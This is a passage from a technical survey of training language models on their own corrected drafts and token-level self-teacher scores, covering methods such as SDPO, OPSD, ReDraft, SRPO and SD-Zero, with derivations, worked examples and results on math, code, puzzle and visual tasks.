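*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions. Its method, *On-Policy Self-Distillation* (OPSD), resembles SDPO but shows the self-teacher a reference solution instead of feedback. With the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, scoring the full vocabulary did better than the other version by 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points on two mathematics competitions.

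The direction of the KL divergence also matters. SDPO's loss weights tokens by the policy's probabilities, so a token that the policy almost never writes gets almost no push. If the policy gave the plus sign a probability of 0.1% instead of 10%, and the bracket got the difference, the push on the plus sign's logit would be only 0.008. OPSD weights tokens by the self-teacher's probabilities, so the push on a token is $q_t(a)-p_t(a)$, or 0.70 in this example. This should help most at a cold start, when the right tokens are rare. In Zhao and colleagues' test on AIME 2025 with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, OPSD's direction raised accuracy from 36.7% to 43.9% in 50 steps, and SDPO's raised it to 37.5%. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO's direction for their coding experiments and a symmetric mixture of the two for science questions.

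In both methods, the gradient treats the draft's earlier tokens as given, so it leaves out how a different early token would change the continuation. Hübotter and colleagues tried the longer formula that includes this effect and found no measurable gain.

### Why the scores are biased

On average, GRPO's scores point towards higher expected reward. SDPO's do not, as Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge. Over whole answers, lowering the divergence is the same as raising

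$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t\log q_t(y_t)\Big]+H(\pi_\theta),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are. The verifier's reward appears nowhere in this expression. SDPO raises the reward only as far as the self-teacher's preferences agree with it.

Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao (2026), in *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are*, work out what agreement would require. Let $A^{\pi}(a)$ be the true advantage of a token: the chance of success if the policy writes $a$ and then finishes the answer itself, minus the chance of success before it chooses. The self-teacher's update points in the direction of higher expected reward if, at every position,

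$$\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}=\frac{A^{\pi}(a)}{\beta}-\log Z,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q(a)=\frac{p(a)\,e^{A^{\pi}(a)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The constant $\log Z$ is the same for every token and drops out of the average. The condition is slightly stronger than necessary, because errors at different positions could cancel. The condition has the same form as the ideal target for whole answers, with the advantage in place of the verifier's 0 or 1.

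Even an accurate self-teacher can score a token wrongly, because the token's true advantage depends on how often the policy succeeds when it finishes the answer itself. Suppose the draft has reached `range(1, ` and the policy writes `n` next 90% of the time, then adds the missing `+ 1` in only 10% of those cases. Otherwise it writes `1` and always completes this correctly as `1 + n`. The chance of success is 19% before the choice, 10% after `n` and 100% after `1`, so the true advantages are −0.09 and +0.81. A self-teacher that sees a reference solution containing `n + 1` might give `n` 99% and `1` 1%, for scores of +0.10 and −2.30, which both have the wrong sign. The self-teacher can finish correctly after `n`, but the policy usually can't. Until training at the next token fixes that, the update at this one lowers expected reward.

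Ardywibowo and colleagues therefore train the self-teacher as well, with a reward for right answers and a KL penalty that keeps it near the policy. The self-teacher and the policy share parameters, so updating one also changes the other, and the guarantee does not cover the combined update.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *I-SDPO*, ask when the bias is worth accepting. They model the situation near the best policy $\theta^*$ with two quadratic losses, one for reward with its minimum at $\theta^*$ and one for the self-teacher with its minimum at $\theta^*+b$. If the self-teacher's loss has weight $\lambda$, the combined minimum is at

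$$\theta^*+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\,b.$$

With equal weights, training stops halfway between the two minima, where the excess loss is a quarter of what it would be from following the self-teacher alone. This error remains however long training runs, unless $\lambda$ shrinks. One method therefore uses the self-teacher only for prompts on which every draft fails, where GRPO provides no training signal, and uses GRPO for the rest. With sixteen drafts per prompt, the self-teacher is used for 18.5% of prompts if each draft has a 10% chance of success, and for 2.8% if each has a 20% chance. Hübotter and colleagues tried a simpler mixture, a weighted sum of the two kinds of score.

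*Le Critique* (2026) avoids the bias by giving the privileged context to a *value function*, a model that estimates the chance of success partway through an answer. The reward still determines which policy is best, and a value function that fits perfectly leaves the gradient unbiased. However, the context can't depend on later tokens, so this method, unlike self-distillation, can't use a critique of the finished draft.

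The policy may also be unable to reproduce what the self-teacher does. The self-teacher has a different distribution for each privileged context, while the policy must use one distribution for all of them. With OPSD's direction of the divergence, the policy's optimum is the average of those distributions. *PAST* (2026) proves that matching this average can bring no improvement even when the self-teacher always succeeds. In its example, an answer is a string of bits, and the verifier accepts only strings in which all bits are equal. The policy flips a fair coin for each bit, so with ten bits it succeeds with probability 1/512. The self-teacher sees the whole draft and repeats its last bit ten times, which always succeeds. But the policy sees only the bits before the current position, and given those, the draft's last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The self-teacher's distributions therefore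 average to a fair coin, which the policy already matches, so training changes nothing.

### Style, errors and clipping

Zhang and colleagues, in the ReDraft paper, object to self-teachers on related grounds. They write the self-teacher's distribution over whole answers as the policy's distribution times a weight:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,w(y),\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,c)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

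The ideal target also reweights the policy, but it gives every wrong answer a weight of zero. The self-teacher's weight $w(y)$ can be positive, and can even exceed one, when $y$ is wrong. For example, the remark "n is missing" could raise the probability of `range(0, n + 1)` from 2% to 6%, which is a weight of 3. That answer includes n but also wrongly includes 0, so the self-teacher would teach a new mistake. A verifier that checked the full list would have rejected the same text as a correction.

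The loss also penalizes every disagreement, including those unrelated to errors. A self-teacher conditioned on an expert's solution may assign higher probability to the expert's connecting words as well as the expert's algebra. Zhao and colleagues measured the divergence on a list of style words, such as "wait", "so" and "maybe", and a list of mathematical words, such as "denominator" and "prime".

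| Model | Divergence per style token | Divergence per mathematical token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.85 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.79 | 0.06 |

In these measurements, the self-teacher ran in a mode that reasons at length and the policy in a mode that answers directly. This mismatch does not by itself explain the difference for the smallest model, whose figures were still 0.68 and 0.12 with both in the direct mode. The measurements cover only ten problems, and the lists are crude. For example, "wait" counts as style, though models often use it when they begin to correct themselves.

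Zhao and colleagues reply with *clipping*. Each token $a$ in the vocabulary contributes $q(a)\log\frac{q(a)}{p(a)}$ to OPSD's divergence, and they cap each contribution at a limit $\tau$:

$$\sum_t\sum_a\min\!\left(q_t(a)\log\frac{q_t(a)}{p_t(a)},\;\tau\right)$$

With the smallest model, clipping prevented a decline in accuracy on AIME 2024 that otherwise occurred within 100 steps. But the formula treats style words and decisive tokens alike, so clipping removes the largest corrections along with the largest differences of style. *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets $\tau$ to 0.05. In the running example, the plus sign contributes $0.7\times\log(0.7/0.1)=1.36$, which is 27 times that limit. A capped term is constant, so it has no gradient. Implemented exactly as written, the loss would give the plus sign no upward push until the policy's probability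 for it reached about 65%, and the terms for the other tokens would push it slightly down.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the objection with two drafts, coloring each token by its score. The digits that decided the answer received little of the total score, and some were pushed in the wrong direction. Two drafts are too few to measure how common this problem is. The runs also had clipping switched off, so they show the problem clipping is meant to solve, but not how well clipping solves it.

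The context probably matters too. A full reference solution gives the self-teacher many more ways to differ from the policy than a remark about one mistake does.

### Training a refiner and a policy together

In *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (SRPO), Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) start from human preferences instead of feedback or reference solutions. Each preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt, drawn from the same source, and a person chooses between them, so nobody has to write a correction. Choi and colleagues avoid training a refiner by SFT partly because it could learn to answer the prompt and ignore the draft. They judge their refiner by whether its answer beats the draft it was given.

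Let $P(y'\succ y\mid x)$ be the probability that a person prefers $y'$ to $y$, and write $\pi_\dagger(y'\mid y,x)$ for the refiner, which sees the prompt and the draft. The objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\pi_\dagger}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_\dagger}\Big[P(y'\succ y\mid x)\Big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\dagger\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

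The refiner maximizes this quantity, which rises when people prefer the refiner's answer to the draft and falls as the refiner moves away from the reference model. The policy minimizes the same quantity by writing drafts that even the best refiner can hardly improve. The policy also has a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which carries a plus sign because the policy is minimizing.

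Problems of this kind usually require two models to adapt to each other over many rounds. Here the best refinement of a given draft doesn't depend on how often the policy writes that draft, so the refiner's half has a solution of its own. The calculation is the one that gave the ideal target:

$$\pi_\dagger^*(y'\mid y,x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid y,x)\,e^{P(y'\succ y\mid x)/\beta}}{Z(y,x)}$$

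Putting this refiner back into the objective leaves $\beta\log Z(y,x)$, the most that a refiner can gain on draft $y$ after paying the KL charge. The policy then minimizes the average of this gain plus its own charge, and the solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(y,x)}\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\pi_\dagger^*(y\mid y,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid y,x)}.$$

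The second form follows because an answer compared with itself wins half the time. Its fraction compares how often the trained refiner and the reference model return the draft unchanged, so the policy comes to favor answers that the trained refiner leaves unchanged. The regulariser of Ma and colleagues uses a similar idea, since it has almost no effect when the refiner repeats the draft.

Suppose there are two answers, and people prefer the better one 80% of the time. The reference model gives both answers equal probability, with or without a draft in its prompt, and $\beta=0.5$.

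| Draft | Weight on the better answer | Weight on the worse answer | Refiner's gain, $\beta\log Z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | $e^{0.5/0.5}=2.72$ | $e^{0.2/0.5}=1.49$ | 0.37 |
| Worse | $e^{0.8/0.5}=4.95$ | $e^{0.5/0.5}=2.72$ | 0.67 |

Dividing each weight by its row's total gives the probability that the refiner writes that answer, which is about 65% for the better answer whichever draft it is given. The policy weights each answer by $1/Z$, which is 0.475 for the better one and 0.261 for the worse, so it also produces the better answer about 65% of the time.

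This refiner is optimal for the objective, yet it has a repair rate of 65% and a break rate of 35%. The KL penalty causes the breaks by keeping the refiner close to a reference model that assigns the two answers equal probability. With $\beta=0.1$, the repair rate would be 95% and the break rate 5%.

### From the two-player objective to regression

Nobody can compute $Z(y,x)$ for real answers, because it is a sum over all possible texts. Choi and colleagues eliminate it. Write $\rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ for the policy's change from the reference model, and $\rho_\dagger(y'\mid y)$ for the refiner's. Taking logarithms of the two solutions and combining them gives

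$$\frac{P(y'\succ y\mid x)}{\beta}=\rho_\dagger(y'\mid y)-\rho(y)-C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Swapping the two answers gives a second equation with the same constant. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$2P(y'\succ y\mid x)-1=\beta\big[\rho_\dagger(y'\mid y)+\rho(y')-\rho_\dagger(y\mid y')-\rho(y)\big]$$

In the example, the policy and the refiner have each raised the log probability of the better answer by 0.256 and lowered that of the worse one by 0.344. The bracket is therefore 1.20. Half of that is 0.6, which equals $2\times0.8-1$.

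Every quantity on the right is a log probability that a model can compute. Training therefore becomes a least-squares fit on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\beta\big[\rho_\dagger(y_w\mid y_l)+\rho(y_w)-\rho_\dagger(y_l\mid y_w)-\rho(y_l)\big]-1\Big)^2\Big]$$

The target is 1 because each label records one person's choice. If 80% of people choose the better answer, 80% of the labels are +1 and the rest are −1, so the fitted value converges to their average, 0.6.

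A single model plays both roles, with a draft in the prompt when it acts as the refiner. This loss constrains only the sum of the two roles' changes, so Choi and colleagues add another that trains the refiner alone. It comes from the refiner's solution in the same way:

$$P(y'\succ y\mid x)=\tfrac12+\beta\big[\rho_\dagger(y'\mid y)-\rho_\dagger(y\mid y)\big]$$

### The robustness argument

Neither solution depends on where the answers in the preference pairs came from. Choi and colleagues call the method robust for this reason, and contrast it with DPO and the closely related IPO. IPO's solution weights each answer by $e^{\bar P(y)/\beta}$, where $\bar P(y)$ is the answer's average chance of beating the other answers in the data. Adding more weak answers to the data can therefore change which answer gets the largest weight.

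They demonstrate this with three answers. C beats A 70% of the time and beats B 75% of the time, so it is the best. A beats B 99% of the time. The three answers are equally common in one dataset, and B makes up 70% of the other. The formulas give the following policies for $\beta=1$ and a uniform reference model.

| Answer | IPO, equal data | IPO, mostly B | SRPO, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
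| A | 36.2% | 39.2% | 35.5% |
| B | 25.7% | 25.6% | 25.7% |
| C | 38.2% | 35.2% | 38.8% |

With the skewed data, IPO favours A because A beats B so often. When Choi and colleagues trained on 10,000 pairs from each dataset, DPO and IPO both switched to A, while SRPO kept C.

The example also violates an assumption that DPO makes but SRPO doesn't need. DPO assumes that each answer has a fixed score and that the difference between two scores determines how often one answer beats the other. Under that assumption, if C beats A 70% of the time and A beats B 99% of the time, C would beat B 99.6% of the time, but in the example it does so only 75% of the time.

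The robustness argument holds only for the exact solution, which requires unlimited data, a model that can represent it, and a source that sometimes produces every relevant answer. With 10,000 pairs, SRPO's policies differed slightly between the two datasets. The derivation shows only that the solution doesn't depend on the source of the answers. Choi and colleagues also describe it as independent of the training task, but different prompts, or people with different preferences, would change it.

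### The refiner's competence and the reference model's role

SDPO assumes that, after reading the feedback, the model gives higher probability to tokens that help the policy succeed, but not that it can write a correct answer. Hübotter and colleagues' initial self-teacher failed every attempt on about four-fifths of a set of hard programming problems, yet training on its scores still led to solutions. However, a model that uses feedback poorly gives poor scores, and SDPO has no later check to catch them.

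The basic SDPO loss contains no reference model. A stabilized version adds one to the self-teacher. It conditions both the current model and the reference model on the feedback, raises their probabilities to the powers $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ respectively, and multiplies the results. In OPSD, the reference model is the self-teacher. Zhao and colleagues freeze it at the initial policy, so it can neither deteriorate nor improve during training.

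SRPO trains its own refiner, so it doesn't need a good one at the start, but it does rely on the preference labels. If people tend to choose longer answers, the refiner learns to lengthen drafts and the policy learns to write long ones.

The reference model appears in SRPO's solution both as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which anchors the policy, and as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid y,x)$, which anchors the refiner. The second term can change the policy substantially even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose that in the two-answer example the reference model returns any draft unchanged 90% of the time. The refiner can then gain little on either draft, because changing one incurs a large KL penalty. It repairs the worse answer only 17% of the time, and the policy gives the better answer a probability of 53% instead of 65%.

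## Training experiments on tasks with checkable answers

Four studies from 2026 tested written corrections and token scores on puzzles, mathematics, code and images, where a program can check the answers. In all four, policies generally learned more from corrections than from reward alone. Their results conflict on whether the refiner should write a correction or score the draft.

### Gains over reward alone

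Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with critiques from a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which is about thirty times as large. Llama wrote a draft, and Qwen3 wrote a critique of under 200 words that ended with a verdict. If the draft was wrong, Llama tried again. Training combined ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts with the unweighted update on corrections. The table gives the percentage of first drafts that were correct when Llama saw no critique.

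| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts with critiques | Training on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 |

The first three tests are puzzles: working out which speakers are lying, measuring how far each cell of a grid is from the nearest zero, and finding a route past obstacles. A program generated 19,800 training puzzles of each kind and 200 test puzzles in the same style. For the mathematics tests, the policy trained on a separate collection of 17,000 competition problems.

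On Knights and Knaves, training on corrections beat one-attempt GRPO by 43 points. The advantage was 2.2 points on MATH500 and 3.0 on AIME, or about one problem out of 30. Training on a larger and harder collection of problems gave similar advantages of 4.0 and 1.6 points. Song and colleagues attribute the difference between the Knights and Knaves and math results to how closely the training problems resemble the test problems.

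One-attempt GRPO had no access to the larger model, which may partly explain its lower scores. Two-attempt GRPO received the same critiques, so it is the fairer comparison. Its first drafts were usually no better than those of one-attempt GRPO, except on Binary Matrix, where practice at revising raised first-draft accuracy to 95% and training on corrections added only 2.6 points.

In mathematics, critiques helped the policy almost as much after training on corrections as before. Before training, a critique raised accuracy on MATH500 from 37.6% to 58.3%, a gain of 20.7 points. After training, a critique raised it from 54.8% to 72.5%, a gain of 17.7 points. One might expect such a small change when each critique concerns a single draft.

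Song and colleagues also trained the policy to predict the critiques, without imitating any corrections. This did better still on all three puzzles (88.0% on Knights and Knaves) and on MATH500 (56.7%), so some of the value of text feedback comes from the critique itself. Feedback Descent, which uses feedback to rewrite the prompt without changing the model's parameters, stayed at 5.5% on Knights and Knaves.

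The ablations changed one part of the update at a time, on Knights and Knaves and MATH500. They tested the clipped importance weights described earlier and compared two baselines. On both tests, using the drafts' average reward as the baseline worked better than using the corrections' average reward. Plain SFT on the successful corrections did worse than the unweighted update with either baseline, which suggests that the wrong corrections also carried useful information.

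Hübotter and colleagues improved Qwen3-8B without a stronger model by training it on 131 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The self-teacher received the error messages from failed tests and, if another draft had solved the problem, that draft as a sample solution. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, averaged over three runs. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many drafts.

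Training and evaluation used the same problems, though the evaluation ran twice as many tests on each program. The result is therefore good evidence that SDPO finds solutions faster, but weak evidence of how well it works on new problems. The researchers also compare the result with Claude Sonnet 4's score of 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but the comparison is uneven because of the reused problems.

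The science and tool-use experiments with SDPO did hold out questions for testing. These tasks provided no error messages, so the only feedback the self-teacher was given was a successful answer from the same group of attempts. After five hours of training, SDPO averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67% across five subjects and two models. SDPO scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons, but roughly nine-tenths of its total advantage came from chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. In biology, GRPO scored higher with both models.

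To find out where SDPO's advantage in coding came from, Hübotter and colleagues averaged its scores over each draft, so that every token got the same number, as in GRPO. This version still beat GRPO, so the feedback itself helped. Scoring the most probable token at each position did better, and scoring the 100 most probable did best, so the feedback's placement within the draft helped too.

Training also worked better when the self-teacher changed slowly or not at all. When the self-teacher was the current policy with feedback, the best accuracy in 90 steps was 36.1%, and training eventually broke down. A self-teacher frozen at the start reached 48.8%, a slowly updated copy reached 49.3%, and a mixture of the current and initial self-teachers reached 50.6%.

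### Tasks the policy cannot yet do

Zhang and colleagues chose two tasks on which reward gives almost no guidance. They trained the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL to read clocks and to put the pieces of a picture cut into four back in order. Before training, the models read almost no clocks correctly and solved 3.75% and 5.25% of the jigsaws, about the rate expected from guessing among 24 possible orders. They began at 44% and 52% on a third task, counting objects.

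GPT-5.5 wrote an expert answer for every prompt. These answers were the SFT targets, the reference solutions for ReDraft's revisions, and the self-teacher's privileged context in OPSD. The table shows the gain on the new task and the change on eight tests of earlier skills, in percentage points.

| Task and model | SFT on expert answers | ReDraft | OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, 3B | +10.1 / −6.6 | +12.8 / +0.5 | +7.4 / −0.3 |
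| Jigsaw, 3B | +68.8 / −2.6 | +77.5 / −1.1 | +2.4 / −0.2 |
| Clocks, 3B | +76.4 / −3.7 | +84.9 / −0.8 | +43.1 / −0.5 |
| Counting, 7B | +12.1 / −61.9 | +11.4 / −0.6 | +4.4 / −20.7 |
| Jigsaw, 7B | +70.3 / −7.3 | +71.6 / −2.0 | +14.3 / −2.6 |
| Clocks, 7B | +79.9 / −17.7 | +83.5 / −4.8 | +44.4 / −13.1 |
| Mean | +52.9 / −16.6 | +56.9 / −1.5 | +19.3 / −6.2 |

ReDraft's four-point lead over SFT is weak evidence that it works better, because each result comes from a single run and ReDraft took about 50% more training steps on average. It is safer to conclude that corrections taught the new tasks about as well as expert answers did.

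GRPO failed on both cold-start tasks, except on the jigsaw with the larger model, which sometimes found the right order by itself. In the other runs, the reward rose only because more answers followed the required format. Counting was the only fair test of rejection sampling, because many drafts were already right. On that task, rejection sampling gained 1.0 and 1.3 points, while ReDraft gained 12.8 and 11.4.

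ReDraft's revision prompt states the target answer, and the 3B model could rarely repair a draft without it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5.5 edit the 3B model's drafts, changing only what was wrong. Training on the edited drafts gave 85.8% on clocks and 79.3% on jigsaws, compared with 76.4% and 72.5% for training on answers that GPT-5.5 wrote from scratch. Because GPT-5.5 supplied the knowledge in both cases, this is better evidence than the main comparison that keeping the 3B model's own text helps it learn.

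### Forgetting of earlier skills

The eight tests of earlier skills cover documents, charts, diagrams, photographs and science questions. ReDraft lost less than SFT in all six runs. The averages exaggerate the difference because one SFT run, in which the 7B model fell from 80.8% to 18.9% after learning to count, accounts for most of SFT's mean loss of 16.6 points. Without that combination of model and task, the difference is still large, with mean losses of 7.6 points for SFT and 1.6 for ReDraft, but the ratio drops from 11 to below 5.

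The comparison with OPSD is less clear than Zhang and colleagues suggest. With the 3B model, OPSD lost less than ReDraft on jigsaws and clocks, but it also learned much less. With the 7B model, ReDraft lost less on all three tasks.

Zhang and colleagues then trained one policy on all three tasks, which is closer to how developers work. When they mixed the tasks, the 7B model scored 78.4% on earlier skills with ReDraft and 31.6% with SFT. When they taught the tasks one after another, it scored 75.9% with ReDraft and 33.9% with SFT. On the new tasks, SFT was ahead by less than a point in the mixed run, and ReDraft was ahead by more than five points in the sequential run.

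Their main evidence for why ReDraft forgets less is the perplexity gap described earlier for the 3B model. The gap also appears in the 7B model, where median perplexity is 5.90 for the expert's answers, 1.30 for the model's own failed drafts and 1.47 for its verified corrections. A policy needs few changes to its probabilities to learn text it already predicts well.

One of their clock examples shows why the perplexity is low. The draft covered the three hands under separate headings and gave the time as 06:08:30. The correction kept the headings and nearly all the sentences, but changed the positions of the hands and gave the time as 03:30:38. Because it stayed so close to the draft, it also kept muddled reasoning, including the statement that the hour hand "is at 3 and 30 seconds". The verifier accepted the correction because it checked only the final time.

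Perplexity alone cannot explain the loss of earlier skills. With the 7B model, the clock corrections had a median perplexity of 1.41 and lowered scores on earlier skills by 4.8 points, while the jigsaw corrections had a median of 2.75 and lowered them by only 2.0. With the 3B model, perplexity was 4.00 for the jigsaw corrections and 1.28 for the failed drafts, so a verified correction can also be quite far from the policy.

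The size of the change in the model's parameters doesn't explain forgetting any better. SFT changed them by 0.65% of their original size, ReDraft by 0.56% and OPSD by 0.41%, yet the model forgot more on average with OPSD than with ReDraft. The drafts that GPT-5.5 edited give more direct support for a link between lower perplexity and less forgetting. Their median perplexity was 3.29, against 8.16 for the answers GPT-5.5 wrote itself. On jigsaws, training on the edited drafts lowered scores on earlier skills by 0.5 points, compared with 2.6 for GPT-5.5's own answers. The difference was smaller on clocks, where scores fell by 3.0 and 3.7 points.

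Hübotter and colleagues found much less forgetting in their coding experiment. They tested the trained models on following exact format instructions, on general and creative-writing prompts, and on broad knowledge. The average score was 43.5 before training, 42.4 after SDPO, 41.8 after GRPO and 41.4 after SFT on the self-teacher's successful answers. Creative-writing scores fell most, from 13.7 to 11.1 after SDPO, 10.8 after GRPO and 8.9 after SFT. The differences between methods are small, so their ranking is uncertain. But even SFT lowered the average by only about two points when the model itself had written the targets, which fits the idea that training on expert text causes much of the forgetting.

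### Learning to revise from a right-or-wrong signal

A critique, an error message or an expert solution gives the refiner some information about what to fix. *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gave the refiner only a verdict on whether the draft was right. A model revises poorly with only this verdict, so the paper's method, SD-Zero, trains it to revise before using it as a teacher.

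In phase one, the policy writes one draft for each of 10,000 questions, and about half of the drafts are right. After a wrong draft, the program adds the sentence "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over." After a right draft, it adds "Let me rephrase the above solution." The model then writes three continuations of each draft, and a verifier discards revisions with wrong answers. This yields 6,000 training examples.

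SFT on these examples has two parts. The first trains the model to write the revision given the draft and the added sentence. The second trains it to write the draft, the added sentence and the revision from the question alone. Unlike the basic loop, this second part also teaches the model to write its wrong drafts before rejecting them. On AIME 2024, the average answer grew from about 3,700 tokens to 8,500.

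Phase two trains the model to answer more directly. The policy writes one draft for each of 9,000 new questions. A copy of the model, frozen at the end of phase one, takes the draft and the verdict as input and scores each token of the draft, much as in SDPO. Answers on AIME 2024 shrink to about 3,500 tokens.

He and colleagues compared SD-Zero with other methods on eight mathematics and coding tests, training separately for the two subjects. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

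| Training | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8 | 41.1 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Self-teacher shown reference solutions | 51.2 | 43.4 |
| GRPO | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| SFT on the policy's own right drafts | 54.3 | 46.7 |
| SD-Zero, phase one only | 57.6 | 50.3 |
| SD-Zero, both phases | 60.3 | 51.5 |

SD-Zero, GRPO and SFT on the policy's own correct drafts each used roughly 220 million generated tokens. Doubling the number of drafts per question helped GRPO only a little. However, GRPO beat SD-Zero with both models on new problems from the collection used for mathematics training. With Qwen, GRPO scored 62.9% and SD-Zero 60.4%. SD-Zero's lead comes from other tests, above all LiveCodeBench, where Qwen scored 82.6% with SD-Zero and 62.6% with GRPO.

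Most of the improvement came in phase one, when the model's answers also doubled in length. The extra room to reason may explain part of that gain, but it cannot explain the final result, because accuracy rose again in phase two while the answers became shorter than the original model's.

Phase two alone raised Qwen's average only from 49.8% to 51.4%. Both parts of phase one helped, but learning to write the whole sequence improved first answers much more than practice at revising did. Training only on the whole sequence gave 56.4%, and training only on the revision gave 52.2%.

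### Written corrections or token scores

Hübotter and colleagues also trained a policy by SFT on the successful answers of their initial self-teacher. It reached 42.7% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 48.8% from token scoring. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, written corrections did better, gaining 56.9 points to token scoring's 19.3. The two experiments differ in too many ways for either result to refute the other, but the other findings help narrow down the cause of the disagreement.

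Zhang and colleagues emphasize the cold start. A draft with several connected errors gives a self-teacher little to work with, while a written correction can replace the whole chain. This may well widen the gap between ReDraft and OPSD, but it can't explain all of it. ReDraft gained about twice as much as OPSD both on clocks, where almost no answers were right before training, and on counting, where about half were.

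Token scores can also work when the model almost never solves a problem at first. Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B separately on each of nine programming problems that it solves in fewer than 1 in 2,000 drafts. Within 2,750 attempts, training with SDPO produced a solution in 53.2% of cases, against 41.5% for repeated sampling without training. They had kept only problems that at least one method solved, which inflates the absolute rates, but the comparison is still evidence against the view that scoring needs a warm start.

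The self-teacher's input seems to matter more. OPSD's self-teacher was given a solution in GPT-5.5's style, so many of its scores may have reflected wording. SDPO's self-teacher was given error messages and the policy's own solutions. ReDraft's refiner was also given the expert's answer, but it edited the policy's draft, and the result kept the policy's style.

He and colleagues also found that a self-teacher with reference solutions helped little, adding only 1.4 points for Qwen and 2.3 for Olmo. In a separate test with Qwen3-4B, the policy's AIME 2024 score fell from 73.5% to 63.7% when it was allowed to reason at length during this kind of training. With long reasoning switched off during training, the score was 73.3%. Phase two of SD-Zero also did little when an untrained refiner was given only the verdict, so removing the reference solution isn't enough. Token scores seem to need a context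 that gives information about the error without pulling the policy towards someone else's way of writing.

Verification can't explain the disagreement, because both studies kept only successful answers for SFT. But it does affect whether written corrections are worth using. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, where it scored 41.0% before training. SFT on the model's own correct drafts raised this to 55.2%, and SFT on verified revisions raised it to 63.0%. SFT on unverified revisions raised it to only 52.9%, slightly less than SFT on the correct drafts.

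Zhang and colleagues ran OPSD without clipping, which probably lowered its scores. But when they trained it for 70% more steps and picked the best checkpoint, its mean gain rose only from 19.3 to 23.4 points. Clipping limits harmful updates without adding information about the right answer, so it seems unlikely to close a gap of more than 30 points. It could plausibly have reduced OPSD's losses of 20.7 and 13.1 points on earlier skills, but nobody has tested this.

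The tasks differ in how good the refiner's answers were. In the coding experiment, the initial self-teacher was right 42.5% of the time when given error messages and sample solutions, and SFT on its answers reached 42.7%. The match may be a coincidence, but a policy that imitates a fixed set of answers has no obvious way to become much more accurate than the model that wrote them. SDPO surpassed the initial self-teacher even when the self-teacher was frozen, because each new draft brought new feedback. On the visual tasks, the refiner had the target answer in its prompt and could write a right answer far more often than the policy could, so the policy had much more to gain by imitating it.

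The coding experiment also gave credit for solving the same problems used in training, while Zhang and colleagues tested on new images. A fair comparison would use one task and one privileged context, turn clipping on, and generate new written corrections as the policy improves. None of the four studies did this. For now, written corrections look better when the refiner knows the answer and a verifier can check the result, while token scores look better when the feedback identifies errors but the refiner still fails on many problems.

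### Small models and few rounds

The policies in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Today's best models are much larger and get far more of their first drafts right on tasks like these, which leaves fewer errors to correct. The large gains came mostly on puzzles and visual tasks where the policy scored near zero before training, so they are poor evidence of how much a strong model would gain.

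The experiments also relied heavily on verifiers to filter the corrections, and open-ended tasks have no such verifiers. On the clock task, ReDraft's verifier discarded 43% of the 3B model's corrections, even though the prompt stated the target answer.

The studies also ran few rounds of correction with an improved refiner. Zhang and colleagues built their corrections once, before training began, so the corrections became less like the policy's own text as the policy changed. Hübotter and colleagues updated the self-teacher continually, but their coding runs lasted only 80 or 90 steps. In experiments with SD-Zero, He and colleagues replaced the frozen refiner with the improved policy once. Accuracy on mathematics rose by at least three more points and had not levelled off when they stopped.

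## Training experiments and developers' reports on open-ended answers

Stories, advice and other open-ended answers have no verifier, so a person or a model must judge whether a correction is better than the draft. The judge's mistakes end up in the training targets. If 70% of a refiner's corrections are improvements, and a judge accepts 80% of the improvements and 20% of the other corrections, about 10% of the accepted corrections are no better than the drafts. The policy would probably learn little from these mistakes if they were random, but a judge that favors long answers makes the same mistake repeatedly, and the policy learns to write longer answers.

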